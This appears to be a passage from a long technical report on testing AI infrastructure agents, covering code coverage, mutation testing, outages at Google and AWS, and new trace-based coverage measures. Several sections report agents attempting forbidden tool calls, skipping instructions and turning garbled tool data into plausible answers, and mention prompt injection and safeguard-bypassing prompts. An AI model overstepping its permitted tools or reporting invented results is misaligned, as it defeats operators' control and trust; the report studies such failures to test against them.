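None of the tasks involves infrastructure, although some of the difficulties are the same. A travel agent has to keep track of what it has already done as it searches for flights, holds a seat and confirms it, as the shop's agent does in its own work. But the tasks are short (ReAct needed two to five tool calls on average in the baseline runs), and the "system" was a small table of data that nothing else was changing. The faults were also unrelated to the task, whereas a slow read_metrics call may be a symptom of the incident the agent is investigating.

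The benchmark also makes timeouts easier to handle than they are in real operations. In Gupta's published algorithm, a timeout returns an error without running the tool, so retrying is always safe. An agent that handles those timeouts well could still roll the shop back twice if a timeout occurred after the first rollback had run. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may recover from errors better, but leaving out this kind of timeout would limit what the test shows about any model.

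### Which parts developers test

Hasan and colleagues collected about 127,000 test functions from 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications built on them. They manually sorted a sample of 759 functions by the part of the agent each one tests.

| Part of the agent | Share of tests in frameworks | Share of tests in applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, parsers, databases and similar resources | 29.7% | 39.2% |
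| The model and its planning | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | About 1% | About 1% |

Guardrails, timeouts, rate limiters and access controls form one of the four most tested categories, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on the harness to refuse dangerous calls. Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers test what they can control, because a test of a live model may fail at random and block a release.

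The low share for the model is less alarming than it looks, because unit tests are a poor way to judge a model. The low share for prompts is harder to defend. Developers write prompts as fixed text, and changing one sentence can alter what the agent does in every incident. If someone edits the shop agent's instructions from "delete unused volumes" to "delete volumes to free space", every unit test with a scripted model will still pass, since the scripted replies don't depend on the prompt. Hasan and colleagues recommend keeping a set of prompts with known good results and rerunning it whenever the model changes. The study counts only Python files that follow a standard naming rule for tests, so it may miss projects that already keep such checks in other files.

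Developers also test the harness unevenly. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points and found that existing tests tried every outcome in 50 percent (15 of 30) of the policy checks, which decide whether an action is allowed. The share was 38 percent for code that handles tool calls and 18 percent (9 of 51) for code that recovers from errors. A developer can test a policy check with one allowed action and one forbidden action. Testing recovery takes more work because the developer has to recreate the state of an agent halfway through a failed repair. The shop's agent would depend on its rollback code in that state.

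*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 87.3 percent of them and tests aimed at security or safety in 60.5 percent. Only eight projects, or 5.1 percent, had tests for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read) or similar attacks. The shop's agent would be exposed to prompt injection if text that customers type into a form ends up in the logs. These figures count the projects that have any such tests and don't measure how good the tests are. Some of the tests cover problems close to the shop's. For example, OpenHands, a coding agent, tests its cleanup of old sandboxes (isolated workspaces), including cases where the list of sandboxes runs over several pages.

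Dai and colleagues also found that 152 of the 157 projects give the agent several ways to do similar things, so a check on one route may not cover another. If the shop's developers added a general command line as a seventh tool, the agent could delete a volume through it without passing the guard on delete_volume, and every test of that guard would still pass. Testers should list every route to a dangerous action and send the same forbidden request through each one.

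### Requests that nobody scripted

*Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Donheiser, 2026), an article on Red Hat's developer site, describes a hypothetical agent that passes all its unit tests after an update but then searches the web every time a user says "Hello". The harness parses each request correctly and runs the search tool without error. The fault is in the model's decision to search, which tests with a scripted model can't catch because the script replaces the model's decisions.

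An infrastructure agent can make a more harmful mistake of this kind. Suppose the shop's checkout slows down because its card payment processor has an outage. The shop released a new version an hour earlier, so the agent blames the release and asks for roll_back_release. The request is well formed, no freeze is in effect and every precondition holds, so the harness correctly carries out the rollback. The checkout stays slow, and customers lose their saved baskets because the older version cannot read the format they were saved in. A tester could script this request, but only after guessing that the model might make it. To find out whether and how often the model makes it, the tester has to give the live model a slow checkout and let it choose what to do.

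## Code coverage and what it shows about safety

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during its tests. A tool records which parts run and marks those that don't. It can show, for example, that several thousand harness tests pass without any of them reaching the line that refuses a fourth restart. For an infrastructure agent, coverage measures only the harness and the code of the tools, because the model's choices are not written in code.

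### Four measures on one deletion rule

Suppose the shop's developers add a routine that clears out volumes nobody needs. Leaving aside backups and approval, its rule is "delete if old and unused":

```python
def clean_up(volume):
    if volume.old and volume.unused:
        delete_volume(volume)
```

Testers have four common ways to measure how thoroughly a suite tests code like this:

- Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests execute. One test with a volume that is both old and unused runs all three lines, which gives 100 percent.
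- Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. The `if` can come out true or false, so the same test gives only 50 percent. A second test, with a volume that is neither old nor unused, brings it to 100.
- MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision independently. For "old", this takes two tests that differ only in the volume's age and end differently.
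- The mutation score is the share of small planted errors that the tests catch. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one error, and runs the tests on every copy. Testers call such a copy a mutant, and a test kills it by failing.

A typical mutant of this rule has "or" in place of "and".

| Test | Old | Unused | Correct rule | Mutant with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Deletes | Deletes |
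| B | No | No | Keeps | Keeps |
| C | Yes | No | Keeps | Deletes |
| D | No | Yes | Keeps | Deletes |

Tests A and B give full line and branch coverage, but the mutant passes both. In production it would delete any old volume, including the one that holds the orders. Tests A, C and D satisfy MC/DC, since A and D differ only in the volume's age, and A and C differ only in whether the volume is in use. Both C and D kill the mutant.

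The tester can plant five more errors in the same condition: dropping "old", dropping "unused", reversing the whole decision, making it always true, and making it always false.

| Tests | Line coverage | Branch coverage | MC/DC | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | No | 2 of 6 |
| A and B | 100% | 100% | No | 3 of 6 |
| A, C and D | 100% | 100% | Yes | 6 of 6 |

One of the three mutants that survive tests A and B omits the "unused" condition. Python stops evaluating an "and" at the first false condition, so in test B the program never checks whether the volume is in use. It checks only in test A, where the volume is unused.

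MC/DC remains practical as conditions are added. The full guard on delete_volume requires at least five conditions: no pod uses the volume, a protected backup exists, an engineer has tried restoring from it, an engineer has approved the deletion, and no freeze is on. Testing every combination of these five takes 2⁵ = 32 tests, while MC/DC takes six, one in which every condition holds and one for each condition failing alone.

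But MC/DC treats "old" as a yes or no. If the code computes it as `age_in_days > 30`, a mutant with `>=` deletes volumes a day early, yet tests with volumes aged 5 and 400 days still pass. Only a test with a volume aged exactly 30 days kills this mutant. No test can kill a mutant that behaves the same as the original. For example, if ages are whole numbers, `> 30` and `>= 31` always give the same answer. Testers try to leave such equivalent mutants out of the score, but a person usually has to judge which mutants are equivalent.

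### A fully tested rule that deletes a volume in use

In these tests, the tester sets "unused" by hand. On the real cluster, the value comes from Kubernetes. Querying Kubernetes about every volume takes time, so a developer caches the answers, and the harness refreshes the cache every ten minutes.

At 2:00 a.m. the harness records that no pod uses the volume orders-copy. At 2:04 an engineer attaches the volume to a pod to recover some lost orders. At 2:06 the agent asks to clean up. The rule still evaluates "old" and "unused" as true because it relies on the 2:00 record, so the volume is deleted. The rule behaved exactly as it did in test A. Tests A, C and D still pass, and the test suite still catches all six mutants.

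A tester could catch this by attaching the volume after a refresh and then requesting the cleanup. But every coverage figure for the rule is already at 100 percent, so a coverage report would not prompt anyone to write that test. The guard that read only the first page of attached volumes was equally easy to cover in full.

Coverage tools also cannot flag missing code. If no developer wrote the check for a freeze, no line shows up as unexecuted. A British data center lost power in October 2026 because of a missing condition of this kind. A cable fault cut one of its two power feeds while engineers had the breaker on the other feed open for repairs. The controller that starts the backup generators measured voltage on the far side of the open breaker, so it treated that feed as healthy and sent no start command. The batteries ran out, and the disruption lasted just over six hours. According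 to Google Cloud (2026), the logic did not verify both the voltage and the breaker's position. Tests could have satisfied MC/DC for the logic as written without checking the breaker's position, because it was not one of the conditions.

For an agent, the largest omission from code coverage is the model. A line in the harness such as `tools[name](**arguments)` passes the model's request to a tool. The same lines run whether the model rolls back a release that broke the checkout or an unrelated one, as in the example of the card processor's outage. Coverage is no more informative about prompts. A 400-line prompt stored as one string counts as a single statement, and the coverage tool marks it as covered as soon as the program loads it.

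Code coverage is more useful for finding lines that nobody has tested than for showing that the lines that ran are safe.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Researchers have long disagreed about how closely a test suite's coverage tracks its ability to find faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines each, including a compiler and a database. They drew random suites of fixed sizes (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from each program's existing tests, with 1,000 suites of each size and 31,000 in all. They then measured each suite's coverage and counted the mutants it killed.

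Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but size could explain much of this, since larger suites tend to cover more code and catch more errors. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate. Two stricter measures, branch coverage and a close relative of MC/DC, were little better than statement coverage at predicting a suite's effectiveness. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage helps to identify under-tested parts of a program but should not be used as a quality target.

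Their treatment of equivalent mutants is a weak point. Checking tens of thousands of mutants by hand was impractical, so they counted every mutant that a program's full suite missed as equivalent. For Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft documents, this removed 35 percent of the mutants. They acknowledge that this method tends to overestimate the number of equivalent mutants, so some of those removed were probably real errors that the suite failed to catch.

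At the same conference as Inozemtseva and Holmes, Gopinath and colleagues presented *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), which reports a result that seems to contradict theirs. Gopinath and colleagues reasoned that developers seldom compare test suites and usually want to evaluate the one they have, so they compared many open-source projects with one another. Statement coverage predicted the share of killed mutants better than branch or path coverage did, and adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes object that the result about size may mean little, because size and coverage overlap so much and coverage was already in the model.

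In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) argue that experimenters should not hold test suite size constant. Suites usually grow because developers add tests for more functions, so size, coverage and fault detection rise together. Large suites with low coverage are rare in practice, as are small suites with high coverage. Random suites of a fixed size are therefore a poor model of the suites developers write.

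The mutation score, which both 2014 studies used as their measure, is disputed. As Chen and colleagues recount, Just and colleagues studied 357 real bugs and found that test suites that killed more mutants tended to find more real bugs, even after controlling for coverage. Papadakis and colleagues examined 231 of these bugs and found that the correlation became weak or negligible when they held suite size constant.

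The dispute matters less to the shop than to managers who want a number to aim for, because even a strong correlation across thousands of suites is weak evidence that any one guard works. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, a page of guidance for agent developers, recommends keeping test coverage above defined thresholds for all of an agent's capabilities. If a team applies this to lines of code, developers can reach the threshold with tests that check nothing. A test that calls clean_up and ignores the result raises line coverage as much as one that checks the result, but it kills a mutant only if the program crashes. The shop could set a coverage threshold and also require a high mutation score for the few functions that permit or refuse dangerous calls.

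### Requirements first, coverage afterwards

Under DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find code that those tests don't run. The standard requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and branch or line coverage for less critical levels. Inozemtseva and Holmes cite the same rule for the most critical software from the standard's predecessor, DO-178B.

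When the tests don't run some of the code, the engineers have to find out why. They may have written too few tests for a requirement, or the code may do something that isn't in any requirement. It may be dead code that they should remove, or code that they switched off on purpose for this aircraft.

The shop already has its requirements, in the form of the preconditions and invariants for its six tools. Suppose the tests for all of them pass, but the coverage report marks two lines as never executed:

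```python
    if volume.name.startswith("tmp-"):
        delete_volume(volume)
```

Months ago a developer added a shortcut for temporary volumes. A tester aiming for 100 percent coverage could write a test that supplies a volume named tmp-1 and expects the agent to delete it. Coverage would reach the goal, but the test would then fail if someone removed the shortcut. The aviation procedure requires someone to decide first whether the agent should ever delete a volume because of its name. PocketOS and the "-old" example suggest that the agent should not guess what a volume is for.

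Measuring coverage revealed code here that no requirement justified. Tests written from requirements can reveal missing code. For example, a test that switches on the freeze and requests a change will fail if nobody wrote the check for the freeze. Neither method catches a requirement that nobody thought of or coded, such as the breaker's position in the data center.

### Error handling deserves the coverage first

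If a team can't cover everything, code that handles errors is a good place to start. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They call a failure catastrophic if most or all users lose service or data.

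In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had mishandled a non-fatal error. Many of the mistakes were trivial, such as error handlers that were empty or contained only a comment like "TODO". Yuan and colleagues also built Aspirator, a checker that looks for such patterns without running the program. It found 143 new bugs and bad practices that developers have since fixed or confirmed.

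The shop's guard could contain the same kind of mistake:

```python
try:
    attached = storage.list_attached_volumes()
except TimeoutError:
    attached = []   # TODO: retry
```

A timeout is harmless by itself, but this handler leaves the list of attached volumes empty, so the guard treats every volume as unused and permits any deletion. If no test makes the interface time out, a coverage report will mark the last line as unexecuted. A test that triggers the timeout and checks that the guard refuses the deletion would expose the bug, but one that checks only that the program keeps running would cover the line and pass despite the bug.

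Yuan and colleagues conclude that simple tests of error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures. Almost all the failures they studied could be reproduced on three machines or fewer, so a small test cluster is enough for most of these tests. However, reproducing a failure usually requires several inputs in a particular order, and code coverage does not record that order.

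The 92 percent figure describes only catastrophic failures, so it doesn't show how often a bad error handler leads to one. But it makes the gap described in the previous section look worse, since existing tests try every outcome at only 18 percent of the decision points in agents' error recovery.

### Coverage in ten agents

That finding comes from Xiong and colleagues, who also ran the developers' own tests for ten open-source agents and measured the tests' coverage and mutation scores. Most of the agents write or review code. The others browse the web, do research or serve as general assistants, and none of the ten operates infrastructure. Each had at least 10,000 GitHub stars and a test suite that the researchers could run.

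The study focuses on "LLM-dependent harness code", meaning every statement whose data or execution depends on the model's output, directly or through other statements. Xiong and colleagues wrote a tool that finds this code by starting at each call to a model and following the result through the program. In the shop's agent, this code would include the parser, the guards and the retry limits, but not the code that connects to the cluster at startup.

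| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| OpenHands | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
| Aider | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
| SWE-agent | 44.81% | 44.15% | 24.11% |
| Browser Use | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| PR-Agent | 27.09% | 25.76% | 16.91% |
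| GPT Researcher | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Mean | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

On average, the tests run less than half of the code that turns a model's output into action, and they miss two thirds of the errors planted in it. Because coverage is low, the tests never reach about 38 percent of the planted errors. They execute about another 26 percent but still pass, either because their checks are too weak or because the wrong value never reaches anything that a test inspects.

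Code coverage and mutation scores can differ widely. Kimi Code's tests execute nearly 93 percent of its lines but miss 29 percent of the planted errors. Xiong and colleagues calculate mutation scores by dividing by all mutants, including equivalent ones, which no test can detect, so even a perfect suite might score below 100 percent. They also used one mutation tool for Python and another for TypeScript. The three agents with the highest scores are the three they group as TypeScript projects, so some of that lead may come from the tool.

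Line coverage for a whole project can be higher than coverage of the code that depends on the model. GPT Researcher's tests execute 26 percent of all its lines but only 11 percent of its model-dependent lines, and in eight of the ten projects the model-dependent code has lower line coverage than the rest. This code makes up 22 percent of the lines on average but 32 percent of the branches, so it contains more decisions per line than the other code.

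Xiong and colleagues inspected 700 decision points by hand. The tests tried every outcome at 26 percent of them, only some outcomes at 25 percent and none at 50 percent. Code that controls the order of the agent's work had the worst coverage, with 14 of 98 points fully covered. In the shop's agent, this kind of code would decide whether to continue, stop or hand over to a person, so the rule about paging an engineer after ten minutes would depend on it.

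Developers of commercial infrastructure agents may test their harnesses more thoroughly than this, but the study gives no evidence either way. A customer who wants to know would have to ask for the test coverage of the model-dependent code specifically.

### Generating the missing tests

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for the uncovered code. It finds lines that no test reaches, prompts the model for a test that would reach them, runs the test and repeats the process. General test-writing tools work in much the same way, but they often produce stand-ins that would never occur in practice, such as a tool call without a required field. HarnessTester's prompts instruct the model to follow the formats and sequences that the harness's components require of each other. The model can also look up the definition of any class or function it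 needs to imitate.

HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25.84 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.41, using two hours per project and the inexpensive model GPT-5-mini. The gain in line coverage was 76 percent larger than that of the best rival tools according to the paper's abstract, but 82 percent larger according to its results section. Without the help on formats and sequences, HarnessTester's gains were about half as large.

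The researchers also checked whether the new tests find real bugs. They collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed in the ten projects and that no existing test could expose. Each tool received the faulty version and the name of the function or class to test, but no description of the bug. HarnessTester found 43, compared with 15 for the version without the extra help and two for the best rival tools. Running faulty code is much easier than recognizing that its result is wrong, and HarnessTester missed the other 207 bugs even with their locations provided.

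HarnessTester targeted 100 functions per codebase in recent releases and found 122 bugs for about $82 in model costs. Eighty-eight were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those when the paper came out. Eleven of the new bugs were in Roo Code, whose developers had closed the project to new reports. HarnessTester found five bugs in Kimi Code, three of them new, despite that project's high code coverage.

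One of the new bugs would matter in an infrastructure agent. Browser Use saves a history of its actions and blanks out passwords and other secrets before writing it to a file. The function that does this for lists handled text and dictionaries (sets of named values) but left inner lists unchanged. HarnessTester's test put a made-up credential in an inner list, saved the history and found the credential in the file. In the simplified code that Xiong and colleagues print, the function is a single statement, so a test with any ordinary list covers all of it without detecting the bug. An infrastructure agent's history might contain database passwords, and many people may be able to read it after an incident.

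### Two outages in conventional automation

Two large outages in 2025 show which faults code coverage can and can't reveal when automation changes a running system. Neither involved an AI agent, and the accounts of both come from the companies that ran the systems.

On 12 June 2025, requests to Google Cloud began to fail in every region. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request has permission and stays within its quota. On 29 May, Google had added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The new code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did, so the code that later failed never ran during the release.

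Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control had no error handling for blank fields, so it crashed when it read the policy, and crashed again each time it restarted and reread it. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the new code everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in one large region, because the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it.

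A list of the new lines that ran during the release would have shown that the careful regional rollout had not tested this code. But running the code might not have revealed the bug. A test with a complete policy would have covered the path without a crash, and a coverage report could not have shown that the check for blank fields was missing, because it lists only lines that exist. Google's remedy is to put such changes behind feature flags, switches that let engineers turn new code on gradually. Google says a flag would have exposed this problem in staging.

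The AWS outage of October 2025 came from code that ran routinely. DynamoDB, a database service, depends on records that tell customers' programs which network addresses to use. One program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for these records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that one can take over if another fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence:

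1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, which was true, and began to apply it. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's regional address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor started its routine cleanup, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

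All network addresses for DynamoDB in the region disappeared. The damaged state kept every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Customers could reconnect to DynamoDB after about three hours, but failures in services that depend on it continued into the next afternoon.

Separate tests of the check, the update and the cleanup could run every line involved and still pass. The failure required two processes to run those lines in a particular order, and line coverage records only whether each line ran. MC/DC would not have helped either, because the check gave the right answer when the Enactor made it.

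The cleanup resembles the mutant of the shop's rule without the word "unused". AWS describes the cleanup as selecting plans by age and does not mention a check on whether a plan was in use. Adding that check would have been only a partial fix, because an Enactor could still have put the old plan into use between the check and the deletion. To prevent this, the check and the deletion have to happen as one step that no other process can interrupt.

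This kind of error has more time to happen with the shop's agent. An ordinary program may act milliseconds after reading a value, but the model may spend a minute reading more logs between reading that a volume is unused and asking to delete it. A tester can reproduce the problem with a scripted model and a stand-in for the storage interface that pauses on command. The test lets the guard confirm that the volume is unused, pauses the deletion while it attaches the volume to a pod, and then lets the deletion continue. It passes only if the storage interface itself rejects the deletion because the volume is attached.

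## Coverage of tools, paths and operating conditions

Code coverage leaves out the model's choices, so in 2026 several groups of researchers proposed measures based on records of an agent's runs instead of its lines of code. Each measure starts from a list of things that tests could exercise, such as tools or written instructions, and gives the share that the tests reached. An untested item doesn't lower the score if it is missing from the list.

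### Five measures of an agent's runs

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines five measures, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the shop's end-to-end tests have called every tool except delete_volume.

| Measure | Formula | The shop's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool coverage | Tools called ÷ tools available | 5 of 6 tools: 0.83 |
| Path coverage | $d \div \left(d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}\right)$ | 40 paths seen, about 60 estimated: 0.67 |
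| State coverage | $1 - e^{-s/\lambda}$ | 100 states seen, λ = 100: 0.63 |
| Boundary coverage | Parameters tried at an extreme value ÷ parameters that have extremes | 2 of 4 parameters: 0.50 |
| Model coverage | Models tested ÷ models the agent should support | 1 of 2 models: 0.50 |

The tests have a tool coverage of 0.83 because they never call delete_volume, the only tool whose damage is permanent. The score would be the same if they had skipped read_metrics instead. A single call to delete_volume would raise it to 1.0, even if the agent deleted the wrong volume. Bhardwaj acknowledges that tool coverage ignores how the agent uses a tool.

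A path is the sequence of actions and tools in one run. Nobody can list every path an agent might take, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula called Chao1 from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how many species they have missed. It estimates the number of unseen paths as *f₁*² ÷ (2 × *f₂*), where *f₁* is the number of paths seen exactly once and *f₂* the number seen exactly twice. Coverage is the number of different paths seen divided by the estimated total. If the shop's tests produced 40 paths, 20 of them once and 10 of them twice, the estimate of unseen paths is 20² ÷ (2 × 10) = 20, and coverage is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. If the next run takes a new path, coverage falls to 0.65, which is reasonable because a new path suggests that more remain. Because a path does not include the details of each call, restarting the checkout and restarting the orders database while it repairs its files can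 count as the same path.

State coverage depends on λ, a number that the tester chooses. A state combines the agent's place in its workflow, the data it holds and its recent conversation. The tester groups similar states, and the score compares *s*, the number of groups that the tests reached, with λ, the number the tester expected. Changing λ from 100 to 50 raises the shop's score from 0.63 to 0.86 with no new tests. Bhardwaj concedes that testers need test results to set λ.

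Boundary coverage can reward bad behavior. For example, the lowest value for scale_service is zero pods, and a live agent can reach it only by taking a service offline. A tester can instead request zero pods from a script, as in the harness tests, but then the result doesn't show what the model would do.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five (the fifth root of their product). A zero in any of them makes the overall score zero, but it can easily hide smaller gaps. The shop's overall score is 0.61. Adding a test that calls delete_volume would raise it to 0.64, while adding one that calls read_logs with the longest period it allows would raise it to 0.67. Bhardwaj also proposes releasing a new version automatically if its tests pass and overall coverage reaches a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.6, the shop could release an agent that had never deleted a volume in a test.

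Testers can compute coverage from recorded runs, including runs in production, so it requires no extra model calls. It is unknown whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. Bhardwaj states that they do, under "mild regularity conditions", and says that the experiments confirm this. Those experiments cover 5,250 runs in online shopping, customer support and programming. He reports their token use (tokens are pieces of text), cost and duration, but no coverage scores and no planted faults. In a further experiment the agents passed every task, so the results cannot show whether coverage predicts failures. He describes experiments with planted faults as "in preparation".

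Bhardwaj also proposes planting errors in the agent instead of in its code, for example by dropping an instruction from the prompt, removing a tool or swapping the model. This could expose the gap in the shop's unit tests, which still pass when someone removes the word "unused" from the prompt. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, the tests catch a planted error only if the results change by more than chance would explain. Planting errors would check a test suite more directly than the coverage formulas do, but he gives no scores for it either.

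### Which agent may use which tool

In some systems, several agents delegate tasks to one another. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) represents such a system as a graph. Its nodes are agents and tools, and its edges show which tools each agent may use, which it must not use, and which agents it can delegate to. Tests should reach every agent and every edge.

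Suppose the shop splits its agent into a coordinator with no tools, an investigator with the two reading tools, and a repairer with the other four. The coordinator can delegate to either of the others, and both can hand the task back. If the shop forbids every agent-tool pair it hasn't allowed, testers already have 25 things to cover in this small system.

| What tests should reach | The shop | Ten workflows in the study | Reached in the study |
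|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 | 49 | No total given |
| Permitted agent-tool pairs | 6 | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| Forbidden agent-tool pairs | 12 | 248 | 23 attempted calls (9%) |
| Delegations | 4 | 41 | 31 (76%) |
| Total | 25 | 403 | |

The forbidden pairs are the most useful part for safety. If the investigator never calls delete_volume during the tests, it may have had no reason to. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a forbidden pair as covered only if the record shows explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked attempt. For the shop, a tester might create a reason to delete a volume by giving the investigator a full disk and an urgent request to free some space.

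In the study, a language model wrote a user message for each item, without naming the tool or agent that the message was supposed to reach. If the message failed, the model could try again, up to five attempts in all. Simulated tools recorded every call. All ten workflows came from example code or public projects built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, and the small model GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the messages and ran the agents. (The abstract gives 54 of 75 permitted pairs and 36 of 48 delegations, which don't fit its own total of 403.)

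A high number is good for permitted pairs and delegations, but for forbidden pairs it means that agents tried to break the rules, which happened in six of the ten workflows. In a financial research system, for example, a request for one complete, verified answer could lead the planning agent to call the verifier's tools itself. An operations team might similarly ask an agent to fix the checkout and confirm that it works. For the other 225 forbidden pairs, five attempts by a small model produced no violation, which is weak evidence that the rules would hold against other requests.

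Many of the misses on permitted pairs came from targets two delegations away or from specialists with overlapping jobs. In one workflow, many misses occurred because some of the listed "tools" were handoffs that the test setup could not call. A low score may therefore reflect the tests' ability to steer the agents as much as it reflects the agents themselves.

The tests found 23 attempts to use a forbidden tool, so looking for such attempts is worthwhile. But Kahani and Bagherzadeh did not test whether suites with higher coverage find more faults. They propose doing this in future work, using graphs with deliberate errors such as a missing restriction. They ran each evaluation only once, and the whole set took about 11 hours.

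Structural coverage does not measure whether an agent's answers are correct. In a separate experiment, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made a tool return garbled data, and the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible answer. The test still passed because it checked only that the agent called the right tool, did not crash, gave a reply and did not show the user a raw error message. An infrastructure agent that invents a memory reading from garbled data could pass the same check.

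### Whether the agent followed its instructions

Engineers often give agents written procedures, for example for handling a full disk. Developers call a reusable file of such instructions a skill. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, turn each testable instruction into a sentence of the form "When this happens, the agent shall do that". One of the shop's instructions might become "When restarting a service, the agent shall first save its recent logs." A run then has one of three results:

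- Not covered: the agent did not restart anything.
- Pass: the agent saved the logs and then restarted the service.
- Fail: the agent restarted the service without saving the logs.

An instruction counts as covered even if the agent fails to follow it, because the run still tested it. Unlike a plain success rate, this separates instructions that no test has triggered from instructions that the agent ignored.

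Tan and colleagues extracted 4,283 instructions from 202 skills that accompany the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark of general agent work. They ran five combinations of agent and model three times on every task. A language model then judged each instruction in each run.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Instructions covered | Failed tasks solved after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 43.6% | 30.7% |
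| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 52.9% | 38.7% | 18.1% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.2% | 45.5% | 15.8% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 37.6% | 41.6% | 8.6% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0% | 43.7% | 7.0% |

In every combination, more than half of the instructions went untested. Combinations that solved more tasks did not consistently cover more instructions, but within each combination, successful runs covered 5 to 17 percentage points more than unsuccessful ones. An agent that gets further into a task also reaches more of its instructions, so this difference doesn't show that coverage leads to success.

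Even successful runs followed only 73.3 percent of the instructions that applied, compared with 69.5 percent in unsuccessful runs. This is the most worrying result for operations, because a shop's agent could end an incident while skipping the step that protects the evidence. The figures depend on the judge, which agreed with people on 82 percent of a sample of 359 labels, whereas two people agreed with each other on 96 percent.

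Tan and colleagues also used the failures to reword the skills, giving more emphasis to instructions that the agents had ignored. Agents then solved an average of 16 percent of the tasks they had failed. Some of this improvement may be luck, because an agent that fails a task may pass it on the next attempt with the same wording. The study reports no reruns of the failed tasks with the original wording for comparison. It also doesn't test whether suites with higher skill coverage find more faults.

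Like code coverage, skill coverage can't reveal what was left out. If the shop's procedure for full disks doesn't say to check whether a volume is in use, tests can cover every instruction in the procedure without showing that the most important one is missing.

### Coverage inside the model

An older approach, neuron coverage, measures the share of a model's artificial neurons that the tests push above some level of activity. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that such measures suit image classifiers, where tiny changes to the pixels cause errors, better than language models, where most neurons have little to do with safety. When they added harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones, the average of five neuron measures rose by 22 percent on one benchmark and 43 percent on another, although the new prompts tested nothing relevant. Their own method uses 100 harmful prompts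 to find patterns of activity associated with harm, then measures how many of those patterns a test set triggers. Harmless prompts raised this score by less than 1 percent on the first benchmark. Adding prompts that had bypassed the model's safeguards generally raised it more than adding the same number of random harmful prompts. This comes closer than the other measures to linking coverage with failures found, but the failures are harmful text from chat models with about 7 billion parameters. An infrastructure agent can fail without producing harmful text, for example by issuing a command to delete the wrong volume, and a company that uses a provider's model over the internet usually can't see the activity inside it.

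### Counting the conditions

An agent can call the same tools in the same order and follow the same instructions under very different system conditions. For example, a restart that works on a quiet night may overload the checkout on a busy afternoon. Testers therefore also need to count the conditions in which the agent has to work.

Suppose the shop has ten services, and testers choose 20 kinds of fault, three levels of load (low, normal and high), and noise on or off. Noise here means brief, harmless disturbances that the agent must tell apart from the real fault. If every fault can occur in every service, this gives

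$$10 \times 20 \times 3 \times 2 = 1{,}200$$

scenarios with one fault each. Real incidents can involve two faults at once. There are 200 combinations of a fault and a service, and the number of unordered pairs of them is 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900. With the six combinations of load and noise, this makes

$$19{,}900 \times 6 = 119{,}400$$

scenarios. If each takes half an hour on one test cluster, the single-fault scenarios take 25 days and the two-fault scenarios almost seven years, with only one run of each. These figures still leave out the order in which the two faults appear and the time between them.

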